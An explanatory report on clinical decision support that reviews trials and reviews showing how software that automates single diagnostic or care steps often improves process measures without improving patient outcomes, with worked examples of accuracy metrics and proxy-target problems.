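# When automating one subtask undermines the goal of the whole process: evidence from clinical decision support

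## What a subtask is and how clinical tools are judged

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information, predictions or advice. Most of these tools handle a subtask, meaning one step of a larger process, such as reading an X-ray within the diagnosis and treatment of lung cancer. The end goal is the purpose of the whole process, which in medicine is longer or better lives for patients. A tool can do its step well without bringing patients closer to that goal. For example, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports an English trial of software that moved suspicious chest X-rays up the reading queue. The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not change significantly. Medicine is the best-studied field for this problem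 because hospitals have run trials that measure both the step and what happens to patients afterwards.

### One patient's path

A hypothetical 64-year-old woman has been coughing for a month. Her general practitioner requests a chest X-ray, the usual first test for symptoms that could mean lung cancer. A radiographer takes the image, and later a radiologist reads it and writes a report. If the report raises suspicion, she has a CT scan, which shows the chest in cross-section, and then visits a specialist clinic, where further tests settle the diagnosis. She and her doctors decide on a treatment, she receives it and, if it works, she recovers. Scotland's health service aims to reach the diagnosis by day 21 and start treatment by day 42, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study in Scottish hospitals.

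The tool in that study, qXR, does part of one step, reading the X-ray. It analyses an image within 30 seconds and flags signs of lung cancer so that radiology staff can report flagged images first. People still do everything before and after the reading. The woman benefits only if somebody acts on the flag, the action brings her treatment forward or changes it, and the treatment then works better than it otherwise would have.

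### Why developers automate single steps

To train and compare machine-learning models, a developer needs data, a right answer for each case and a way to score the models' answers. Researchers call this combination a benchmark, which *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines as a dataset plus a metric that a research community shares for comparing methods. This approach dates back to the mid-1980s, when the speech-recognition researcher Frederick Jelinek helped develop the "common task framework": a public set of labelled examples, competitors who all try to predict the labels, and a referee who scores their entries.

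Reading an X-ray fits that framework well because hospitals store the images digitally, experts can label each one, and anyone can count how often a model agrees with the labels. The patient's recovery fits poorly because it takes months or years to observe and depends on the surgeon and the patient's other illnesses as well as on the reading. No dataset records what would have happened to the same patient if the radiologist had read the image differently.

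The result is many narrow products. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) counted every AI device the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025, and found that 78% of the 1,357 were for radiology. Most radiology models detect one finding in one type of image, as Deena Mousa explains in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the total but cover a minority of the scans that US hospitals perform. Even a model that read every image perfectly would take over only part of a radiologist's work. In a 2012 study of three hospitals that Mousa cites, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images.

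Available data can also influence which step gets attention. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) argue in *Machine learning for medical imaging* that few clinical questions arrive as well-posed prediction tasks. They compared how often papers dealt with lung and breast imaging. The shares stayed roughly constant in medical oncology, but in the AI literature the share for lung imaging jumped in 2016, around the time that Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, hosted contests with lung scans. They only suspect that the contests caused the jump, but nothing about lung cancer itself had changed.

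Building narrow tools is reasonable because a developer can find and fix errors in a well-defined step far faster than in a whole course of treatment. Problems arise when people treat a tool's score on that step as evidence of how the patient will fare.

### From fixed rules to language models

Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, trace computer-based decision support to the 1970s and divide the systems into two types. Knowledge-based systems apply IF-THEN rules written by people. For example, if a patient already takes drug A and the doctor orders drug B, the system warns that the two interact. One such system prompted intensive-care nurses to measure blood glucose on the schedule set by a local protocol, and episodes of dangerously low glucose became less frequent. The other type uses machine learning, in which a model derives patterns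 from past cases. Clinicians can read a written rule and check it against a guideline, but they can seldom do this with a learned model, so they depend much more on tests of how it performs.

Clinical decision support has long relied mostly on fixed rules. In January 2025, the review *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* still described most of it as rule-based alerts, which often come at the wrong moment or miss the clinical context.

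Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and reply in text, have since spread quickly. Unlike the older rule-based systems, they can work with ordinary clinical notes, summarise long records and propose diagnoses, as *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, over 80% of responding physicians used AI professionally, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care.

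A language model has no fixed subtask, which complicates testing. The same program can answer a question about a dose and then one about a rash. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a study in the medical journal JAMA, reports on 271 million questions that more than 950,000 US clinicians put to one AI service between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the questions concerned treatment and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis and exam questions, so the scores mostly measure something other than treatment, the subject clinicians ask about most often.

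### How to measure a tool's accuracy

The usual accuracy measures all come from one table. Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray at their general practitioner's request and 10 of them have lung cancer. (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* gives the real figure in England as about 14 in 1,000.) A tool reads all the images and flags 108.

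| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the X-ray | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Tool does not flag it | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition that the tool does not flag, here 891 of 990, also 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here only 9 of 108, or about 8%. About eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms, although the tool is "90% accurate" by both other measures.

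Positive predictive value depends heavily on who the patients are. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 people have lung cancer, the same tool flags 180 of them along with 80 of the 800 others, so 69% of its flags are correct. Simple accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is also misleading. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 990 of the first 1,000 people but would find no cancer.

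Most machine-learned tools give a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the tool flags a patient. A lower threshold might catch the tenth cancer but would also flag more healthy people. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the invented group there are 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of one person with cancer and one without. If the person with cancer has the higher score in 8,910 of them, the AUROC is 0.90.

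*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is no AUROC above which a tool is worth using. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The paper illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then appear to need no advanced surgery. More broadly, the paper argues that statistical measures of this kind cannot settle whether doctors should use a model, because they leave out how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

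### Structure, process and outcome

Accuracy is one of several things an evaluator could measure, and the three ways of judging care in Avedis Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005) help to distinguish them. *Structure* is the setting and means of care, including buildings, equipment and staff qualifications. *Process* is what clinicians do, such as the tests they order and the treatments they give. *Outcome* is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival.

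Donabedian saw a weakness in each. Facts about structure are easy to collect, but their connection to good care is often not well established. Judging process shows whether doctors follow what medicine currently considers good practice, which is useful only as far as medicine is correct. He cited the standard treatment for hips dislocated from birth, which fixed the joint in a position that could cripple Navajo patients who spent much of their time sitting on the floor or in the saddle. Outcomes, he wrote, "remain the ultimate validators" of care. But they can take decades to appear, many things besides medical care affect them, and a bad outcome does not show which step went wrong. He also warned against separating means from ends too sharply, because each intermediate end in the chain of care is a means to the next.

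Donabedian wrote about doctors, so applying his scheme to software takes some interpretation. A tool's accuracy on stored images is closest to structure, because it describes equipment before anyone uses it. Process measures cover what clinicians did once they had the tool, such as how soon they reported the X-ray, how many CT scans they ordered, and whether they followed the guideline. A faster diagnosis belongs here too, as an intermediate end. Patient outcomes are what happened to the woman with the cough, such as whether she lived longer or had fewer symptoms. Anything measured earlier in the chain can only be a proxy for these outcomes.

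Radiologists have a more detailed version of the same ladder, which Fryback and Thornbury proposed in 1991. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are technical feasibility, stand-alone accuracy, changes in the radiologist's diagnosis, changes in treatment, effects on the patient, and costs and benefits to society. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) used it in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* to sort research on 173 products on the European market. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier review, 57% tested stand-alone accuracy and about 24% covered at least one of the four higher levels.

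Evidence of effects on care and patient outcomes is scarcer still for devices on the US market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices and found sensitivity in 24% of them and patient outcomes in three summaries. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of their 1,357 devices to a registered trial. The main result was accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of those trials, a process measure in three, and a patient outcome in three. They found the trials through links in FDA summaries, so they probably missed some that began after a device reached the market. Even if the true number were several times higher, most devices would have no registered trial.

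### Three ways a good tool can fail to help

If a tool does its step well but patients do no better on average, the simplest explanation is that the improvement didn't affect the rest of their care. For example, the radiologist reports the woman's X-ray a day earlier, but the CT scanner has no free slot until next Thursday either way, so she is diagnosed on the same date. The hospital has lost little beyond what it paid for the software.

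A gain in one step may instead be cancelled by harm in another. The tool catches a cancer that the radiologist would have missed, but it also sends dozens of healthy people for CT scans. The queue grows, and another patient with cancer waits longer. One patient gains roughly what the other loses, so the average outcome looks the same as in the case of the full scanner, and only measurements at the other steps can distinguish the two. The difference matters because here the tool already produces a benefit, which would show in the average if the hospital cut the false alarms. In the other case, the hospital would first need more scanner time.

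A tool can also make the whole process worse, and it undermines the goal in the strict sense only when that happens. Mousa recounts an early example from mammography, the X-ray screening of breasts for cancer. Researchers followed 43 US clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven that adopted detection software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer, so women went through extra procedures without benefit. The software was not randomly assigned to clinics, so other changes at those seven may explain part of the difference.

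A randomised trial removes that doubt by assigning the tool at random, so the groups differ only by chance and in whether they got the tool. Its result comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. Many trials report an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other. The odds are the number of people with the event for each person without it, and a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

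*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a review by Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), includes two trials that show how to read these numbers. In one, AI analysed electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to find people whose hearts pump too weakly. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients with the tool and 1.6% without it, an odds ratio of 1.32 with an interval from 1.01 to 1.61. The whole interval is above 1, though barely, so the tool probably led to more diagnoses, which is a process measure. In the other trial, software searched health records for signs of dementia, and the odds ratio for a new diagnosis was 0.84, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.11. That interval includes no effect, a modest gain and a considerable loss, and we cannot tell from this trial which is true.

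## How often decision support improves patients' outcomes

A single trial often leaves as much doubt as the dementia study did, so researchers pool many trials in a meta-analysis. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials of on-screen tools that prompt doctors to give recommended care, such as a vaccine, a drug or a test. The trials included about 1.2 million patients. The tools raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical comparison group, only 39% of patients received that care, so a typical tool raised the share to about 45%.

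Thirty trials also reported yes-or-no clinical endpoints, such as whether a patient met a blood pressure target, was readmitted to hospital or died. The median gain on these endpoints was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.9. Some of them are themselves proxies. Meeting a blood pressure target, for example, matters mainly because high blood pressure can lead to strokes and heart attacks.

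Part of the drop from 5.8 to 0.3 may occur because a treatment helps only some of the patients who receive it. Suppose a tool leads doctors to prescribe a drug to 6 more patients in every 100, and the drug prevents a heart attack in one of every 20 people who take it. The tool then prevents 0.3 heart attacks per 100 patients, even though every step worked as intended. A small gain in endpoints therefore doesn't prove that the advice was bad or that something went wrong later in the process. Kwan and colleagues point out that even a small increase in care such as vaccination is worthwhile, but a small increase in care that is only weakly connected to patients' health may not justify another alert. Their two figures come from different sets of trials, and one is a pooled average while the other is a median, so their ratio is not the share of the benefit that reached patients.

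Results also varied widely between trials. In the most successful quarter, the share of patients receiving recommended care rose by between 10 and 62 percentage points. Tools for children's care did better than others, as did tools that made doctors record a reason for declining the advice, but Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. A hospital therefore cannot tell from this literature whether the tool it is considering will be among the more effective ones. Trials published from 2009 onwards showed no larger gains than earlier ones. The meta-analysis excluded specialised diagnostic tools, such as software that reads images, and its coverage ends in August 2019, before most trials of AI tools.

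### Trials of AI tools

Two reviews from 2026 cover AI tools that clinicians used with real patients. Jain and colleagues found ten studies in primary care, two of which measured outcomes that matter directly to patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, by Taj, Osman and colleagues, includes nine, mostly in hospitals. The table lists the randomised trials from both reviews that compared patient outcomes.

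| Tool and country | Patients | Outcome | With tool | Without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a child's asthma, US | 184 | Asthma flare-up | 12% | 15% |
| Search for similar past cases of muscle and joint pain, Norway | 724 | Important improvement in function | 59.7% | 70.3% |
| Warning of high risk of death from an electrocardiogram, Taiwan | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |
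| Alert for a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram, Taiwan | 13,631 | Death within 30 days | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Sepsis flag with a message to a pharmacist, US | 598 | Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

Neither primary care trial showed a benefit for patients. The asthma trial was too small to show whether the tool helped or harmed. The odds ratio for a flare-up was 0.82, but the interval ran from 0.37 to 1.96, so the tool might have more than halved the odds or nearly doubled them. In the pain trial, about 55% of patients in both groups felt better overall, but fewer of those treated with the tool regained function. That difference was statistically significant, though smaller than the 15% the researchers had set in advance as clinically important. It is hard to attribute the worse result to the tool's advice, because the physiotherapists often didn't use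 the tool as intended and consulted it mainly to reinforce what they already did.

The best evidence that an AI tool can help patients comes from the Taiwanese trial of the death-risk warning. Software estimated each patient's risk of dying from an electrocardiogram and warned the responsible doctor when the risk was high. The group with the tool had about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Most of the reduction was among patients the software classed as high-risk. They died at about 69% of the rate of similar patients in the other group (95% interval 53% to 90%). One would expect this pattern if the warnings caused the benefit, because the warnings concerned those patients, although Taj and colleagues treat the concentration in one subgroup as a reason for caution.

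In the other Taiwanese trial, doctors who received the alert found a weakly pumping heart in 1.5% of patients, compared with 1.1% without it, but deaths within 30 days were about the same. A month may be too short for treatment of a newly found heart problem to save many lives. Taj and colleagues also rated this trial at high risk of bias, partly because the researchers changed the definition of the main outcome after registering it.

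Four of the nine studies in the review reported lower mortality, but only the trial of the death-risk warning assigned the tool at random. The other three, two of sepsis alerts and one of a warning system for patients whose condition was worsening, compared hospitals, periods or responses to an alert, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the effect. In the review's only study of a large language model, 50 physicians worked through written cases and were scored on their reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study included no real patients, so it could not measure patient outcomes, unlike a later language-model trial in Kenya.

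Another review of primary care, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026), reached much the same conclusion as Jain and colleagues. Across 11 studies, it found fairly consistent improvements in workflow but limited and inconsistent effects on patients. Four of those studies are also in the review by Jain and colleagues, so the two reviews are only partly independent. Naye and colleagues rated all the randomised trials in their review at high risk of bias, including three that Jain and colleagues gave the milder rating of "some concerns".

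### Why most trials still report success

Two other reviews seem to contradict these findings. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) classed 40 of 54 randomised trials of AI (74%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of tools built into health records, mostly alerts, and found a positive main result in 61%.

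Much of the contradiction comes from what the trials counted as success. In 60 of the 106 trials that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the main outcome was only a process measure. By such a measure, a tool that reminds doctors to prescribe a drug succeeds if they prescribe it more often, even if no patient gets healthier.

Ceccarelli and colleagues counted diagnostic accuracy and adherence as "clinical" outcomes, alongside symptoms and death. Six of the trials they included tested software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. All six measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Finding more adenomas may well prevent cancers, but a trial would have to follow patients after the colonoscopy to show this. Other trials measured HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over recent months that stands in for the later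 complications of diabetes.

Some of the 54 trials did measure patient outcomes, for example with questionnaires about depression or disability from back pain, and improving these is a real success. However, many of the trials tested something other than advice to clinicians. The largest group, with 22 trials, tested chatbots and other adaptive programs, many of which coach patients directly. This group had the most consistent positive results, while results for the 15 prediction and decision support tools were mixed. In addition, 12 of the 54 trials compared the AI with no treatment or a waiting list, which are easier to beat than ordinary care. The 74% therefore cannot be used to estimate how often decision support helps patients.

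### Two recent trials that found no added benefit

Zheng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care*, tested a decision support tool in 30 primary care centres in one district of Beijing. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that it randomly assigned groups rather than individual patients. All 3,390 patients had chronic kidney disease, but only 55% had the diagnosis in their records, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Kidney specialists trained the doctors at all 30 centres, and 15 centres also received the tool. It showed pop-up alerts about missed diagnoses, unsuitable drugs and severe complications, but doctors had to click to see its advice on starting drugs that protect the kidneys.

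| Share of patients | Tool and training: before | After 6 months | Training only: before | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease diagnosis recorded | 59.8% | 81.2% | 48.6% | 76.5% |
| Taking a RAAS inhibitor (kidney-protecting drug) | 46.0% | 61.3% | 44.2% | 59.7% |
| Taking an SGLT2 inhibitor (kidney-protecting drug) | 15.2% | 24.3% | 13.8% | 22.1% |
| LDL cholesterol at target | 55.7% | 82.6% | 55.7% | 81.6% |
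| Blood pressure at target | 49.9% | 49.0% | 45.9% | 48.6% |

Care improved at the 15 centres with the tool, but it improved about as much in the comparison group, so without that group the tool would have looked like a success. The gains in both groups were larger than the district's trends from 2018 to 2022, and Zheng and colleagues think the training probably explains them. The trial therefore measured what the tool added to training, which was very little, and not what it would do for doctors who had no training.

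The tool may have helped with unsafe prescribing. Among patients with badly reduced kidney function, 16.3% took the diabetes drug metformin at the centres with the tool, compared with 24.2% at the others. A smaller share of patients with reduced kidney function also took anti-inflammatory painkillers, 5.2% against 8.3%. The researchers had not listed these comparisons among the six outcomes for the analysis, so they are weaker evidence than the results in the table. Doctors rarely looked at the advice that required a click. The system recorded 735 of these clicks in six months, at centres with 1,912 of the patients.

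The trial did not establish how decision support affected patients' health. Zheng and colleagues had planned to measure hospital admissions for kidney and heart problems over 36 months as the main outcome, but after the six-month results they decided not to continue that phase as planned. They also had not chosen a sample size for the six-month analysis that would detect small effects, and only 12% of the patients who completed follow-up had a new HbA1c result.

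In Germany, Barkhausen, Dijk and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imaging Requests*, tested software that rates how well a requested scan suits the patient's problem. The trial covered 26 hospital departments and 65,764 requests. For the first 16 months, the software scored requests without showing doctors the result (Universität Augsburg, *Wie sinnvoll ist der Einsatz medizinischer Bildgebung im Klinikalltag?*, 2025). Then doctors in 13 randomly chosen departments began to see a traffic-light rating for each request and suggestions for better tests.

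The share of inappropriate requests fell from 7.6% to 6.4% in those departments and from 6.3% to 5.2% in the departments without the feedback. The difference between the two changes was not statistically significant. Costs and radiation exposure did not differ in any relevant way either, according to Universität Augsburg. Morton reports in *CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders* that few doctors changed a request after the software rated it inappropriate. Users found the software slow, and every department stopped using it when the trial ended.

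Because only 7.6% of requests were inappropriate to begin with, even perfect advice that every doctor followed would have changed only about one request in 13. There may be more to gain where inappropriate requests are more common. *Beyond Imaging Overuse*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which appropriate CT and MRI orders rose from 77.0% to 80.1% after departments introduced a decision support tool, although the number of scans did not change significantly.

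In the English trial of X-ray prioritisation, reports came sooner but diagnoses did not. In the German departments, the software did not even change which scans doctors ordered, so there was no improvement for later steps to undo. The German trial is evidence that advice can fail at the first step, but it provides little evidence about whether better ordering would make patients healthier.

### How few devices have a trial of patient outcomes

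Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 registered trials to the 1,357 authorised AI devices, and only three of those trials had a patient outcome as the main result. They defined patient outcomes as death, serious illness, hospital readmission, quality of life, symptoms that affect daily life and the ability to carry out everyday activities. The three trials were counted because they measured such an outcome, whether or not the device improved it.

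The shortage of registered trials is greatest in radiology, the specialty with the most devices. Only three of its 1,059 devices had a registered trial, compared with 12 of 126 in cardiology. Most of the 34 trials were small, with 25 enrolling 500 people or fewer, and companies sponsored 32 of them. Only 12 had posted results in the trial registry, so the public record could easily be more favourable than the full set of results.

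Developers have little need to run larger trials before selling a device. Most AI devices reach the US market after the company shows "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, which usually requires no new trial of patient outcomes. The number of devices keeps growing. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 331 authorisations in 2025 alone. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not examine devices without AI, so the same gap may exist for medical devices in general.

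### What "often fail" means

Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) write in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* that decision support tools "often fail to meaningfully influence the outcomes they target". This is a fair description of the trials. When researchers have measured patient outcomes, they have typically found small gains, and in many trials they have detected none.

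For the great majority of authorised AI devices, no registered trial has measured a patient outcome, and the few that researchers chose to test may be unlike the rest. The evidence therefore doesn't show that most tools do nothing for patients, or that these devices are harmless. Only two of the 11 primary care studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed had planned in advance to measure safety.

Even a trial that measures the right outcome can find "no significant difference" when a tool has a worthwhile benefit. Suppose 10% of patients die without the tool and 9.7% die with it, a gain as small as the median that Kwan and colleagues found. A trial would need about 155,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if it assigned whole clinics rather than individual patients. The median trial in their review had 2,237 patients in total. If a health service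 used the tool for a million such patients, 3,000 fewer would die.

A tool can also be worth using for reasons other than better health. In the asthma trial, the 28 clinicians who answered a survey estimated that reviewing a child's record took 3.5 minutes with the AI report and 11.3 minutes without it. Nobody timed the reviews. If the tool does save time and a larger trial rules out an increase in flare-ups, a clinic would have good reason to keep it even if no child's asthma improved.

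## Choosing what the tool predicts and checking that it can change a decision

Trials that can detect a realistic benefit are large and expensive, so a hospital should first try to rule out tools that are unlikely to help. It can check whether what the tool predicts is a good proxy for the goal, and then whether anyone would act differently after seeing the prediction. Both checks require little more than the tool's documentation and a conversation with the clinicians who would use it.

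### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems offer extra support to patients with complex health needs. To choose these patients, they want to predict who will need the most care. No database records need directly, but insurance records show what each patient's care cost. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that predicted future costs, which health systems then used as a measure of future need.

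Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but costs also depend on whether people can get care. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and hers costs $7,000. A model that predicted both costs perfectly would rank the second woman lower, although she needs at least as much help.

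In the United States, Black patients have more often been in the second woman's position. The algorithm therefore gave them lower risk scores than their illness justified, as *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* explains. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that without this bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of the people selected for extra help, instead of 17.7%.

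A more accurate model of costs would have had the same fault. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm whose predictions were fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Their figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the bias could differ elsewhere. The general problem is called label bias, and *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* suggests asking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A hospital should ask this before looking at accuracy figures, because an AUROC for this algorithm would only have shown how well it ranked patients by cost.

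### How available data change the goal

Developers sometimes know that their prediction target is wrong and use it anyway. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) examined ten papers from 2023 and 2024 about decision support tools that use the free text in health records. For each paper, they identified the clinical goal, worked out what the model would have to predict to serve it, and compared that with what the model had learned to predict. The two did not match in three of the ten papers.

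| Clinical goal | What the model needed to predict | What it learned to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Send patients with low back pain to the best treatment | The treatment that would help each patient most | The treatment to which clinicians had referred each patient |
| Detect depression in cancer patients earlier, because doctors often miss it | Depression, whether or not a doctor had noticed it | Depression that doctors had diagnosed |
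| Sort ear, nose and throat referrals by the hospital's urgency criteria | Urgency according to those criteria | The urgency that staff had assigned in the past, sometimes against the criteria |

The mismatch is most damaging in the depression study, which aimed to find patients whom doctors overlook. The data recorded those patients as not depressed, so if the model correctly flagged one, the evaluation would count that flag as a false alarm.

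All three teams discussed these problems openly. Suitable data either did not exist or would have taken too much time and money to create, so each team used the data it had and relied on a goal those data could support. The referral tool could still speed up sorting, even if it could not improve the sorting itself. The back pain team could still measure how much the text of referral letters added to a model's accuracy, because that comparison works with any target.

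Kernahan and colleagues accept that such aims can be worthwhile research, but they worry that people then lose sight of the original problem. The abstract of the back pain paper, for example, still described models "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients", although nobody had checked whether the patients in the data got better. A reader who wants to know what such a tool does should therefore check how the developers labelled the training cases and compare this with the goal in the introduction.

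Ten papers are too few to show how common the problem is, and Kernahan and colleagues had to judge the data from the published descriptions. They recommend that researchers create datasets to suit the clinical goal, and that developers decide in advance what would count as success and what would make them stop. Without criteria set in advance, a team can always find a goal that its data will support.

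### Why high risk differs from high benefit

A model that predicts the outcome that matters, such as death, can still direct treatment to the wrong patients. A patient's benefit from a treatment is their risk without it minus their risk with it. Suppose treatment lowers the risk of death from 40% to 39% for patients like Mr A, and from 10% to 5% for patients like Ms B. A list ordered by risk puts Mr A first, but treating 100 patients like him would prevent one death, while treating 100 like Ms B would prevent five.

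Risk is a good guide to benefit if the treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. A treatment that removed a fifth of the risk would lower Mr A's by 8 percentage points and Ms B's by only 2. A model trained only to predict who dies cannot show whether a treatment works this way. To find out, researchers have to compare patients who received the treatment with similar patients who did not, or who received it later.

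Hechtman and colleagues compared earlier and later antibiotic treatment in 273,255 hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Of these patients, 48% received antibiotics within three hours and the rest between three and 12 hours. Healio's *Patients with metastatic cancer, shock benefit from earlier sepsis antibiotics* (2024) reports that these two groups stood to gain more from early treatment. Hechtman suggests that a doctor may decide to give such patients antibiotics before being certain of the diagnosis. The study was observational, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the result. Still, a sepsis tool that estimated how much a delay would harm a patient would give the doctor information that a risk score alone does not provide.

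### Better compliance with a sepsis measure

Sometimes an official quality measure replaces the goal. The US government's measure for sepsis care, SEP-1, has 63 steps and covers things like whether staff took blood cultures and gave antibiotics and fluids on time. Hospitals publish their results, which also affect how much they are paid.

Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a language model could improve compliance. They randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians at two San Diego hospitals to two kinds of feedback. In one group, the model checked every sepsis case when the patient left hospital, and the physician received an email about what had gone right or wrong. Physicians in the other group received feedback only on cases in the monthly sample that the hospitals sent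 to the government, and that feedback usually came three to four months later. The model did its own step well, agreeing with expert reviewers in 92% of cases.

| Share of patients | Feedback from the language model | Usual feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Care complied with SEP-1 | 82.9% | 70.1% |
| Fluid requirement missed | 1.7% | 13.2% |
| Antibiotic requirement missed | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Received the full volume of fluid | 74.0% | 66.7% |
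| Admitted to intensive care | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Died within 30 days | 13.9% | 10.7% |

Compliance improved (odds ratio 2.10, 95% interval 1.15 to 3.81), but deaths did not fall. The odds ratio for death was 1.34, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 2.77, so the feedback might have cut the odds of death by a third or nearly tripled them. With 301 patients, the trial was far too small to settle this, and the higher death rate in the feedback group is not evidence of harm.

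Most of the improvement came from the fluid requirement, which a doctor can meet either by giving the full volume or by writing down a good reason for giving less, such as heart failure. The difference in the volume patients received was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better notes about the same treatment.

More fluid would not necessarily have saved lives either. Boussina and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no moderate- or high-quality evidence linking SEP-1 compliance to better survival. A hospital has good reason to use this tool if it wants to raise its score on the measure, but it is not yet known whether the tool would reduce deaths from sepsis.

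### Accurate predictions that changed no decisions

A tool can predict something important without changing any decisions. The REVEAL-HF trial, reported in *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022), tested this with heart failure, a condition in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. The trial randomly divided 3,124 hospital patients into two groups. When clinicians opened the health record of a patient in one group, they saw that patient's estimated risk of dying within a year.

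The estimates were moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.74 among the trial's patients. But Healio (2022) reports that 38.9% of patients in the alert group were readmitted within 30 days or died within a year, compared with 39.3% of the others. The outcomes were similar because clinicians in the two groups did not differ in the heart failure drugs they prescribed at discharge, or in how often they implanted defibrillators or referred patients to palliative care. According to The Hospitalist, Ahmad told the American Heart Association's 2021 meeting that the results cast doubt on the idea that accurate prognostic information alone leads to better decisions.

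One likely reason is that knowing a patient's risk of death does not tell a doctor which action to take. If a drug suits a patient, the doctor should usually prescribe it whether the estimated risk is 15% or 35%. Only 23% of the patients had a clearly weakened heartbeat (an ejection fraction of 40% or less), and defibrillators and several of the best-proven drugs are mainly for this group. The clinicians may have had little to change for many of the other patients.

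The electrocardiogram warning tested in the Taiwanese trial also predicted death, and fewer patients died with it than without it. That tool contacted the responsible doctor only when the risk was high, while REVEAL-HF showed an estimate for each patient in the alert group. A warning may also be more useful when the doctor had not recognised that the patient was in danger. The two trials differ in too many other ways to tell which of these mattered, but they show that the same kind of prediction can help in some settings and not others.

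Before buying a tool, a hospital can check for this problem by giving clinicians a few typical cases with low, medium and high scores and asking what they would do in each. If the answers do not depend on the score, the tool is unlikely to help patients by changing decisions. If they do, the hospital still has to find out whether clinicians would act the same way with real patients.

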